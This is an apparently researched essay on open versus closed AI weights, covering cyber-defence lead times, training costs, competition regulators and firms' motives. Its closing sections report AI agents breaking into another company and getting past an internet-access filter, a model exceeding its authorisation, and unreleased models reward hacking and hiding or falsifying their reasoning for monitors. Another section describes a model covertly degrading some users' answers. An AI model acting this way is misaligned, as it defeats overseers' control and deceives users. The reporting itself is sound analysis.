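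The experiment took more effort than that price suggests. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in all, including preparations, and the attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The team spent a similar amount on Chrome without producing a working attack. Still, the result means that finding and fixing flaws during a head start can help attackers if the fixes become public before users receive them. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them.

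Other systems take far longer to repair. jyn's *a year to fix security* argues that installing repairs is harder than writing them, because critical systems may need an engineer on site or a staged rollout that avoids downtime. A power company running old server software gains nothing from a repair to a newer system. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a defence which stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic of open release calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Delangue is probably right about browsers, but a hospital first has to install the defence, and five months may not be long enough for many hospitals.

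There is a little evidence of how defenders use early access. A paper summarised in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* estimates that access to Mythos raised the number of flaws that 13 large firms disclosed by about 120%, or roughly 36 more per firm each month on a base of 29. That estimate compares them with 267 Chinese technology firms, which couldn't get the model. When the comparison was with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%. Anthropic had chosen the 13 firms, and they may have been putting more effort into finding flaws anyway. Disclosing a flaw also doesn't necessarily prevent an attack.

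### Why a short lag supports both sides

If an open-weight equivalent appears within a few months, supporters of open release can use that to argue against restricting a model permanently. In the invented example, the restriction prevents $30 million in damage a month until the equivalent appears, and almost none afterwards. Customers still lose whatever the restricted model would have done better or more conveniently than the open one. A firm that keeps the same limits for years after the equivalent appears needs another reason for them.

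The same short lag makes a brief restriction more urgent. If open-weight models were ten years behind closed ones, a hospital could replace its old computers at the usual pace. With a lag of five months, each week a firm spends deciding which defenders to admit uses up almost 5% of the time they have to prepare. Based on its own measurements, AISI describes the lag as a short window in which defenders with access to closed models can prepare. This argument supports giving many defenders access quickly rather than keeping the model among a few large customers.

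Lower prices can shorten that period further. At advertised prices in July, one long attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger model. In November, Mediafax reported tests by the company Vals in which a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the goals in two simulated break-ins and a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where DeepSeek's model achieved 21 of 31 goals and OpenAI's achieved 27. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

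Defenders will also need more than one head start, because closed models keep improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a practice network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre also cautioned that the test didn't show whether the models could evade a capable security team. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers in September 2026. If the lag AISI measured in July still holds, an open-weight model with similar skill will appear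 between January and April 2027, though AISI warns that open-weight models may not match the latest jumps in ability on that schedule.

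## Compute and data as barriers to rivals

If every AI developer published its weights, thousands of companies could run the best models and many could adapt them, but very few could train the next one. Defenders of closed firms can use this to answer the charge of protectionism. They can argue that if the price of chips and data already keeps rivals out, a firm gains little by withholding a model and probably has some other reason for doing so. This argument applies to rivals that would need to train their own models, but not to those that could compete by running or adapting a released one.

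### The price of training a leading model

The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. The estimates cover energy and the share of the chips' working life used in the run, not their full price. The amount of computing has grown faster than the cost because newer chips do more calculations per dollar. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

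A final training run is only a small part of what a developer spends, because the developer first runs experiments, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final runs of released models. Pay and company shares for research staff are also a large expense, and made up 29% to 49% of development costs for the models that *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) examined in most detail.

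Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus it filed that October before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

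### Clusters and the money behind them

The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks is the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. In November 2026 its computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Colossus 2 second at about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, third at about 824. A typical one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) centre costs $38 billion to build and equip.

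Developers don't have to own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies, but few developers can rent on this scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares different kinds of chip by converting them into the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same work. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. The ranges of uncertainty are wide, and Google DeepMind could easily have had more than OpenAI. OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years.

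The cloud companies pay for much of this. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $224 billion on capital investments in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to figures in Quartz (2026). In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion in 2026. Some of that money goes to power contracts and maintaining older systems. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier models, so the chips for another competitor exist, but the competitor would have to outbid their current users.

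A newcomer would also need lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips for Anthropic to lease. Broadcom, which profits when such chips are sold, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the rest of the debt, which has no guarantee, pays 8.5%, partly because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to stop the leading laboratories soon. But a newcomer would have to persuade a company like Broadcom to guarantee its debt before it had any customers.

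### Data that newcomers lack

The two students who copied GPT-2 in 2019 collected their training text through Reddit links and paid nothing for it. Reddit now sells access to its users' posts. Google reportedly agreed in early 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year, and a few months later OpenAI signed a deal with the newspaper publisher News Corp reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. A newcomer that bought both licences on the same terms would spend about $110 million a year, in addition to the cost of renting chips.

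Text that is free to read has also become harder to collect. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically, which pages to leave alone. In their 2024 paper *Consent in Crisis*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that in about a year, sites had fully closed off roughly 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites that use its service. Companies that copied the pages earlier still have them. Because robots.txt is only a request, it hinders law-abiding newcomers more than unscrupulous ones.

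Large technology companies have text that nobody else can crawl, such as private messages and what people type into forms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, obtained internal documents from three cloud companies and two AI developers. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports that at least one of the developers had sought, or planned to seek, access to training data from its partner's products. It also reports that one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. This kind of training, called distillation, is an advantage that the developers' terms of service deny to ordinary customers.

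Records of how customers use a model are also valuable because they can help its developer improve it. If a programmer asks for a piece of code, rejects the first version, corrects the second and then runs it successfully, the developer can learn from the record where the model went wrong and what a good answer looked like. A developer with millions of users collects such examples every day, subject to its privacy rules. A developer that publishes its model's weights gets these records only from customers who use its own service, not from those who use copies run by other companies.

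Developers also pay people to write example answers and to judge which of two replies is better, then train the model to produce replies like the preferred ones. In 2022, OpenAI used feedback from about 40 contractors to train an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Many companies can afford 40 contractors, but the work has since moved to harder subjects and better-paid experts. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google had planned to spend about $200 million that year with one supplier, Scale AI, before Meta bought nearly half of Scale and Google began looking for other suppliers.

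This barrier has fallen in some subjects. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, to reason without first showing it worked examples written by people. Instead, it rewarded the model for correct answers that a computer could check, such as solutions to mathematics and programming exercises. The method is much less useful for legal advice, where no program can check whether an answer is good.

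A model's weights partly capture all these advantages. Someone who downloads them gets much of what the model learned from licensed newspapers and paid experts without paying for either, but does not get future records of how customers use it.

### Open weights and concentrated power

Since only a few companies have the chips and the data, some critics of those companies think open weights will do little to weaken them. Widder, West and Whittaker (2024) make the best-known case for this view in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They accept that openness lets people inspect, reuse and build on a model. But a model also depends on data, human labour, programming tools and computing power, and publishing the weights provides none of these. They conclude that openness by itself doesn't disturb the concentration of power in AI.

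Open release may strengthen a large company. If thousands of outside programmers build on its tools, they find faults and suggest improvements without pay, and the company can hire people who already know its systems. Meta, for example, created PyTorch, the software that many developers use to build models. Developers also often pay Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run products built on open models.

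Widder, West and Whittaker object to both sides of the argument about release. They say powerful companies are using claims about openness to influence policy, whether by praising it as good for innovation and democracy or by calling it dangerous. Their argument therefore offers only limited support to critics such as Yann LeCun, who saw open release as the cure for concentrated power.

Their account is right about who can afford to train a leading model, but it is less convincing about everyone else. A hospital that adapts a downloaded model and runs it on its own servers may have paid Nvidia for the chips, but it doesn't need any AI company's permission to keep using the model. It can also change cloud companies without changing models. This is less independence than being able to build a rival to ChatGPT, but many businesses would settle for it.

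### What competition authorities found

The FTC's staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. By January 2025 Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. The developers had promised to spend billions on their investors' cloud services, so some of the money returned to the investors. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that it could rent the computers to others or use them itself if its partner ran out of money.

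The study found signs that these deals left less computing power for smaller firms. A cloud company wrote that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. Another document, from 2023, described "a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of computing and couldn't get them. The FTC staff didn't know whether this was still true when they wrote.

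Moving to another supplier could be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud and still seemed to be moving them 17 months later. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's. The FTC's staff called these constraints areas to watch but did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Two FTC commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported the report only in part, as Ferguson (2025) recorded in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement*.

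The British Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached a similar position. In April 2024 it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It warned that firms controlling computing, data or expertise might restrict access to them to protect themselves. Yet it decided that neither Microsoft's deal with OpenAI nor the two Anthropic deals qualified for investigation under merger law. These decisions depended on questions such as how much control the investor had gained, so they don't show that the deals are harmless.

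Some of the FTC's evidence is out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic both now rent from several cloud companies, and Anthropic uses four families of chips, which should make it harder for any one supplier to dictate terms. In other ways, developers and cloud companies have become more closely tied. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion. Customers buying through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and all three companies offer models that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns investors that these companies can see its prices and might favour their own products. So a developer worth over a trillion dollars by some reports still depends on its competitors for chips and customers, and a new developer would be in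 an even weaker position.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The strongest evidence against compute as a barrier seemed to come from DeepSeek. In December 2024 the company published V3, a model that competed with the leading American ones on many tests, and said that training it had cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It later put the additional cost of turning V3 into R1, its reasoning model, at $294,000.

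According to DeepSeek's own report, the V3 figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of the chips. Ratios that Denain and Wu found at other developers give a rough idea of the missing experiments. Final runs took about 10% of the research computing budget at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the $5.6 million run implies a research computing budget of between $25 million and $58 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost well over $1 billion, but DeepSeek could use them for many models over several years, so counting their full cost toward V3 would be as misleading as leaving it out.

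Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly in line with the normal fall in costs. He said it came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, and that Anthropic had trained one of those, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a few tens of millions of dollars. He was defending his company and American limits on chip exports to China, but his comparison still seems fairer than setting V3's reported training cost of $5.6 million against OpenAI's total annual spending, which is in the billions.

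Many large companies could afford to spend even the corrected amounts. Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in the year to June 2025, about one twenty-third of what OpenAI had spent in 2024, and MiniMax spent $141 million in a year. Z.ai has probably spent more since, but in August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI estimates was about half a year behind the best closed models at hacking. Selling such models is harder than building them. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI.

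### Catching up gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. A rough check is the cost of training a model as capable as GPT-2, which fell from roughly $43,000 in 2019 to $73 about seven years later. That cost halved about every nine months, though part of the fall came from better chips.

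Suppose a leading model costs $400 million to train today. If the computing needed halves every eight months and chip prices stay the same, an equally good model will cost $50 million to train in two years. The five-month estimate would make that about $14 million, and the 14-month estimate about $122 million. Over the same period, the most expensive training runs would also cost more. Their cost has risen tenfold in a little over three years, which is roughly a doubling each year. If that continues, the newest model would cost $1.6 billion in two years. A follower would then pay about one thirty-second as much as a leader, for a model as good as the leader's from two years earlier.

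Developers with far fewer chips than the leader may benefit less than these averages imply. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured improvement came from changes that save more computing as models get larger, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They concluded that efficiency had improved far more slowly for small models.

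Followers can also skip experiments that the leaders have already tried. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to devote a larger share of their spending to final training runs. MiniMax fitted this prediction, but Z.ai didn't. With only three companies to compare, Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion.

Staying several months behind the frontier costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while leading it costs tens of billions. The need for chips keeps nearly everyone out of the lead, but it doesn't prevent a company with moderate funds from producing a model that many customers would accept.

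### Rivals who train and rivals who host

Compute and data barriers mostly affect companies that train their own models from scratch. These companies need chips, data and skilled staff whether or not anyone else publishes weights. If Anthropic released Claude's weights, a small company that wanted to train a better model would still need a computing cluster it can't afford.

Other companies compete by hosting or adapting somebody else's model. Hosting requires servers and customers. Adapting also requires some specialized data and enough computing power for fine-tuning, as it did for Anysphere's coding model. Neither requires paying for the original training run, but both require the model's weights, so the barrier for these companies is the developer's decision to withhold them.

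An invented example shows what the developer protects by preventing other companies from hosting its model. Suppose the model costs $0.20 per million tokens to run and, for simplicity, that its customers use a trillion tokens a month whatever the price.

| Who sells the model | Price per million tokens | Customers' monthly bill | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | $2.00 | $2 million | $1.8 million |
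| The developer and one host | $1.00 | $1 million | $800,000 |
| The developer and five hosts | $0.25 | $250,000 | $50,000 |

When the weights are public, a host can charge $1.00, win most of the customers and still make a good profit. The developer has to match that price, and then another host offers $0.80. Each seller gains by undercutting the others slightly, until the price barely covers the servers and the staff who maintain them. The hosts are selling the same model, so apart from price they can compete on little but speed and reliability. This is why DeepSeek-V3, which had sixteen sellers, was so much cheaper in 2025 than closed models with one or a few sellers.

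If the developer withholds the weights, a company that wants to undercut it must first train an equivalent model. Even if training cost only $50 million, a newcomer that won half the customers at $1.00 would make $400,000 a month after running costs. It would need more than ten years to earn back the $50 million, and by then the model would be worthless.

Hosts can't push the price below what they pay for chips, and chip prices may rise. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that two Epoch AI researchers estimated that the number of tokens the world's computers could produce was growing threefold to fourfold a year while demand was growing about tenfold, though it cautions that the two are hard to compare. In a shortage, hosts with no spare capacity have no reason to cut prices, and much of the profit goes to whoever owns the chips. Widder, West and Whittaker are right to the extent that open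 weights can remove the profit from selling a model without reducing the profit from renting out computers.

### Which rivals the restriction keeps out

High training costs weaken the charge that firms withhold weights to stop others from building frontier models, because the need for chips already keeps most rivals out. The charge still has some merit, since a published model gives a follower a finished base to improve and answers to train on, which could save it a good deal of money. But the follower would still need a gigawatt of computing power for the model after that.

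The criticism that withholding weights protects a developer's revenue from companies that would host or adapt its models still stands, and high training costs strengthen it. A developer that has spent billions on research has to charge customers far more than it costs to serve them. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, and serving its paying customers cost $2.38 billion. If hosts could have sold Claude for 25% above that serving cost, the same usage would have brought in only about $3 billion, roughly half of what Anthropic spent on computing for training, research and internal use. Some customers would have paid more for Anthropic's own service, and an outside host's costs might have been higher. Even so, it's hard to see how the company could have paid for its next model.

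A closed firm can reply that this revenue pays for progress, including safety research. That is a reasonable defence of keeping a product private, but it is a commercial one that a car maker could also use for its designs. A firm that relies on it can't also claim that withholding its weights only loses it sales.

Restricting who may use a hosted model creates the same problem for companies that build products on it. A small security firm that could afford plenty of chips still couldn't offer its clients a service based on Mythos unless Anthropic gave it access, while CrowdStrike could start work in April.

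Withholding its own weights does not protect a firm from competitors that host other developers' models. Amazon has already paid to train Ergo, and anyone with suitable servers can sell access to it. Only limits on what other developers publish would remove that competition, though fixed compliance costs could also drive out small companies that adapt downloaded models.

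## What the firms' own conduct shows about motive

A firm that keeps its weights private protects much of its revenue, so it has a commercial reason for secrecy whether or not it also worries about misuse. Its conduct may show which reason mattered more. If it mainly feared harm, it would be likely to hold back dangerous models even when doing so lost it money, accept limits on itself as well as on others, and give the same reasons in private as in public. If it mainly wanted sales, it would be more likely to restrict whatever its competitors could use and drop any promise that began to lose it money.

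### An email from 2016

OpenAI's founders discussed withholding their research before they had anything to sell. On 2 January 2016, weeks after they had set up OpenAI as a non-profit, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in an email that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He argued that OpenAI's name meant everyone should share in the benefits of AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup".

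OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in a March blog post to rebut a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of betraying its mission. The post cut Sutskever's last sentence short. UPI (2024) printed the rest, in which he added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term because it helped with recruitment.

With the missing words included, the email shows that openness served OpenAI's own interests, presumably because researchers like to publish, and that Sutskever defended secrecy on grounds of safety. This is the reverse of the usual accusation, that firms close their models for profit and use safety as the excuse. Sutskever was responding to an article about a *hard takeoff*, in which an AI system improves so quickly that nobody has time to react. He reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone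 unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind.

So at least one founder had a safety reason for secrecy before OpenAI had products or customers to protect. But the email also suggests attracting staff with a policy the founders expected to abandon.

OpenAI also had a rival in mind from the beginning. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* open with a May 2015 message in which Altman told Musk that people would almost certainly go on developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Wanting to beat Google is another reason to keep results from it, distinct from wanting money.

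The 2016 argument also depended on the belief that AI would suddenly become much more capable. OpenAI has since distanced itself from that belief, as its 2025 remarks about GPT-2 showed, so the email alone can't explain why the company withholds weights now.

### GPT-4's missing details

By March 2023, OpenAI had a for-profit arm and billions of dollars from Microsoft. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model's successes at length, including a score in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam. It leaves out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the contents of the training data and the training method. One chart shows how performance improved with computing, but it gives computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers cannot tell how much GPT-4 used.

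The "GPT-4 Technical Report" omits details of the model's architecture, hardware and training, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI volunteered competition as a reason, so safety was not its only reason for withholding these details. The statement doesn't show how much weight each reason had.

Anyone hoping to use the information OpenAI withheld to repeat the training run needed tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing. That excludes ordinary criminals and leaves mainly governments and other AI companies. The people OpenAI might have feared on safety grounds were therefore nearly the same people it was competing with, so studying the decision cannot cleanly separate the safety motive from the competitive one.

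The training data is a partial exception, because competition looks like a stronger reason than safety for withholding it. Outsiders need to know what went into a model to judge some of its risks, such as bias, and a general description would have done little to help a dangerous rival.

OpenAI published a separate account of the model's risks. It also said it planned to give more technical details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. A firm with mixed motives might sensibly ask for such advice, though OpenAI would choose its own advisers.

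### What Musk's lawsuit added

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. His lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves while failing to open-source their technology or prioritise safety, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The complaints about open-sourcing and safety are in tension, because if Sutskever was right in 2016, OpenAI would at some point have to stop sharing its technology to put safety first.

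Musk testified that "open" had stood for "open source" (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*), which is hard to reconcile with his "Yup". Molo was more careful in his closing argument, saying Musk had given money for safe AI that would be open-source when applicable, which leaves room for exceptions (The New Indian Express, *Musk, OpenAI lawyers begin closing arguments in landmark trial*).

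OpenAI's court victory over Elon Musk is not evidence that its reasons for secrecy were good. After two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The judge had also barred talk of human extinction in front of them.

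Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). If Murati is right, someone at the top of OpenAI was willing to cut short a safety review to release a model. Murati now runs a competing company, and one incident doesn't establish how OpenAI made its other decisions.

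The trial was more revealing about Musk. In 2023 he signed a public letter calling for a pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4. *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether he had disclosed that he was starting his own AI company. A pause would have given that company, xAI, time to catch up. Musk also acknowledged that xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology to train its own models, according to AI Central's *A Billion-Dollar Myth*. He may still have been sincerely afraid of AI, since a newcomer would have been glad to sign whether it feared the leading model or merely envied it.

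### Meta changes its mind twice

Meta became known in AI for giving its models away, starting with Llama in February 2023. On 8 April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos, Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights. Fortune (2026) judged Muse Spark even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold, because other companies could use it only through a private preview for selected partners. Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions. Meta's shares rose 6%, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), though investors may simply have been relieved to see a new model after a multibillion-dollar reorganisation.

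Four months later, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough for a laptop, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Mark Zuckerberg explained why in an essay, arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that the United States should respond to Chinese open models by making better ones instead of restricting access to them. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) notes that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

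Meta also had a business reason to release its models openly. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Openness would set it apart from them and give it a political argument for support. A company in third or fourth place gives up fewer sales by publishing its weights than the leader would.

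Meta released the promised weights in October, when it already had newer models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company would not say whether it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. Meta also kept the more advanced Muse Wonder private. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, cited security and performance, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

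Restricting Muse Wonder is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's principle. If concentrated power is the biggest risk, Meta should most want to share its strongest model. Either safety or profit would explain the restriction better, because the strongest model can do the most damage if misused and is also the one customers will pay for.

Even the reversal between April and August has two good explanations. Strong Chinese models were free to download by then, so publishing a comparable American one added less danger and gave up less revenue. Separating the motives would require a Meta model that was commercially valuable but plainly harmless, or dangerous but impossible to sell, and Muse Spark was neither.

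### The limit that Fable's users couldn't see

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, published at its launch in June 2026, described a restriction that bears directly on competition. When someone asked for help building frontier language models, Fable would give a less effective answer without telling them so. Such requests included help with the software that feeds text into a large training run, the systems that spread such a run over many computers, and the design of AI chips.

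According to the card, as quoted by Stratechery, Anthropic might alter the instructions reaching the model, fine-tune a small number of weights, or use *steering vectors*, sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's safety reason was that its models could now speed up AI development, including their own. It feared helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it admitted it was unsure how serious this danger was. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic argued in the card that a technical limit would also stop the people most willing to break those terms.

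Developers were furious, mainly about the secrecy. Dean W. Ball, an AI researcher and policy analyst, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade a model's work without telling the user. The technology blogger Robert Scoble said he had never seen the AI community so angry at a major release. Both reactions appear in *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch.

The anger is understandable. A programmer who gets poor advice about a training run normally assumes that her question was unclear or the model wasn't up to the task. Under the hidden limit, Anthropic might also have spoiled the answer on purpose, and she could waste a week of expensive computing before suspecting it. Three requests in 10,000 is a small share, but users couldn't know whether theirs were among them. Those whose harmless requests triggered the limit by mistake wouldn't have known to complain,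 so Anthropic would have heard less about its errors. Researchers measuring how well Fable could do AI research would also have got misleading results.

Secrecy had a practical purpose. A rival who sees a refusal can reword the request and try again, but one who gets a plausible, mediocre answer may not realise there is a restriction to get around. Anthropic gave up this advantage soon after the launch. Fable now refuses such requests or passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8, and tells the user in both cases.

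The Batch still objected to the visible version, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build anything that competed with Microsoft's programs. Ben Thompson of Stratechery was less bothered by a company declining to help its competitors, but thought the original policy showed that Anthropic didn't believe anyone else should be building frontier models. That policy also came only months after a dispute in which the Department of War wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. A customer already worried about depending on Anthropic now learned that the company was willing to silently alter its models' answers.

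Anthropic's openness counts in its favour, because a firm that only wanted to sabotage competitors would have done better to keep quiet. It had written about the danger of speeding up other developers in February, four months before the launch, and it announced the hidden limit in a public document.

But the limit didn't match the stated fear very closely. Anthropic was worried about developers with poor safeguards, but it defined the limit by the subject of a request, so the limit would also have applied to a developer with excellent safeguards. The fear was also about other developers, although Anthropic acknowledged in the card that its own models pose similar risks. Slowing everyone else makes the world safer only if Anthropic is more careful than they are. Its leaders probably believe that, but one would expect a company to believe that about itself. The restriction also cost Anthropic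 little, because it affected a tiny share of traffic, much of it presumably from people trying to build competing products.

### Pauses that cost something

OpenAI gave up more in the summer and autumn of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned such run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October. In internal tests, the model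 had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

A training pause is better evidence of concern than a restricted release, because the firm loses progress as well as sales while its competitors carry on. OpenAI was restricting itself as well as its customers.

Still, a firm can be careful for selfish reasons. OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company, and a second attack might have brought lawsuits and stricter laws. Few businesses would want to buy an agent that exceeds its authority. Zuckerberg made the general argument in a September post, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He said that companies whose models cause harm will face serious legal and financial consequences, and that users will reject models that don't act as they intend. He cited Meta's decision to delay Muse by several months for safety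 testing as an example.

Suppose a firm would earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model two months sooner, but the early release might cause an accident that does $100 billion in damage. The firm would bear $10 billion of that damage through compensation and lost customers.

| Chance of the accident | A firm that counts only its own losses | A firm that counts everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
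| 0.5% | Releases (expected loss $50 million) | Releases (expected loss $500 million) |
| 3% | Releases (expected loss $300 million) | Waits (expected loss $3 billion) |
| 20% | Waits (expected loss $2 billion) | Waits (expected loss $20 billion) |

The two firms act differently only when the chance is between 1% and 10%. Zuckerberg's argument works for obvious dangers, but it fails for less likely ones that would mostly harm other people. OpenAI's models had already escaped their controls more than once, so its managers probably thought another incident quite likely, and a firm interested only in profit might have paused too.

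The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also cost less than abandoning the product line would have. By December, OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Doubts inside the laboratories

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported on arguments inside both companies. More than two dozen sources described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. As the models improved, they had become better at earning rewards by cheating, including by getting around safeguards. Some hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

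Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, others wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

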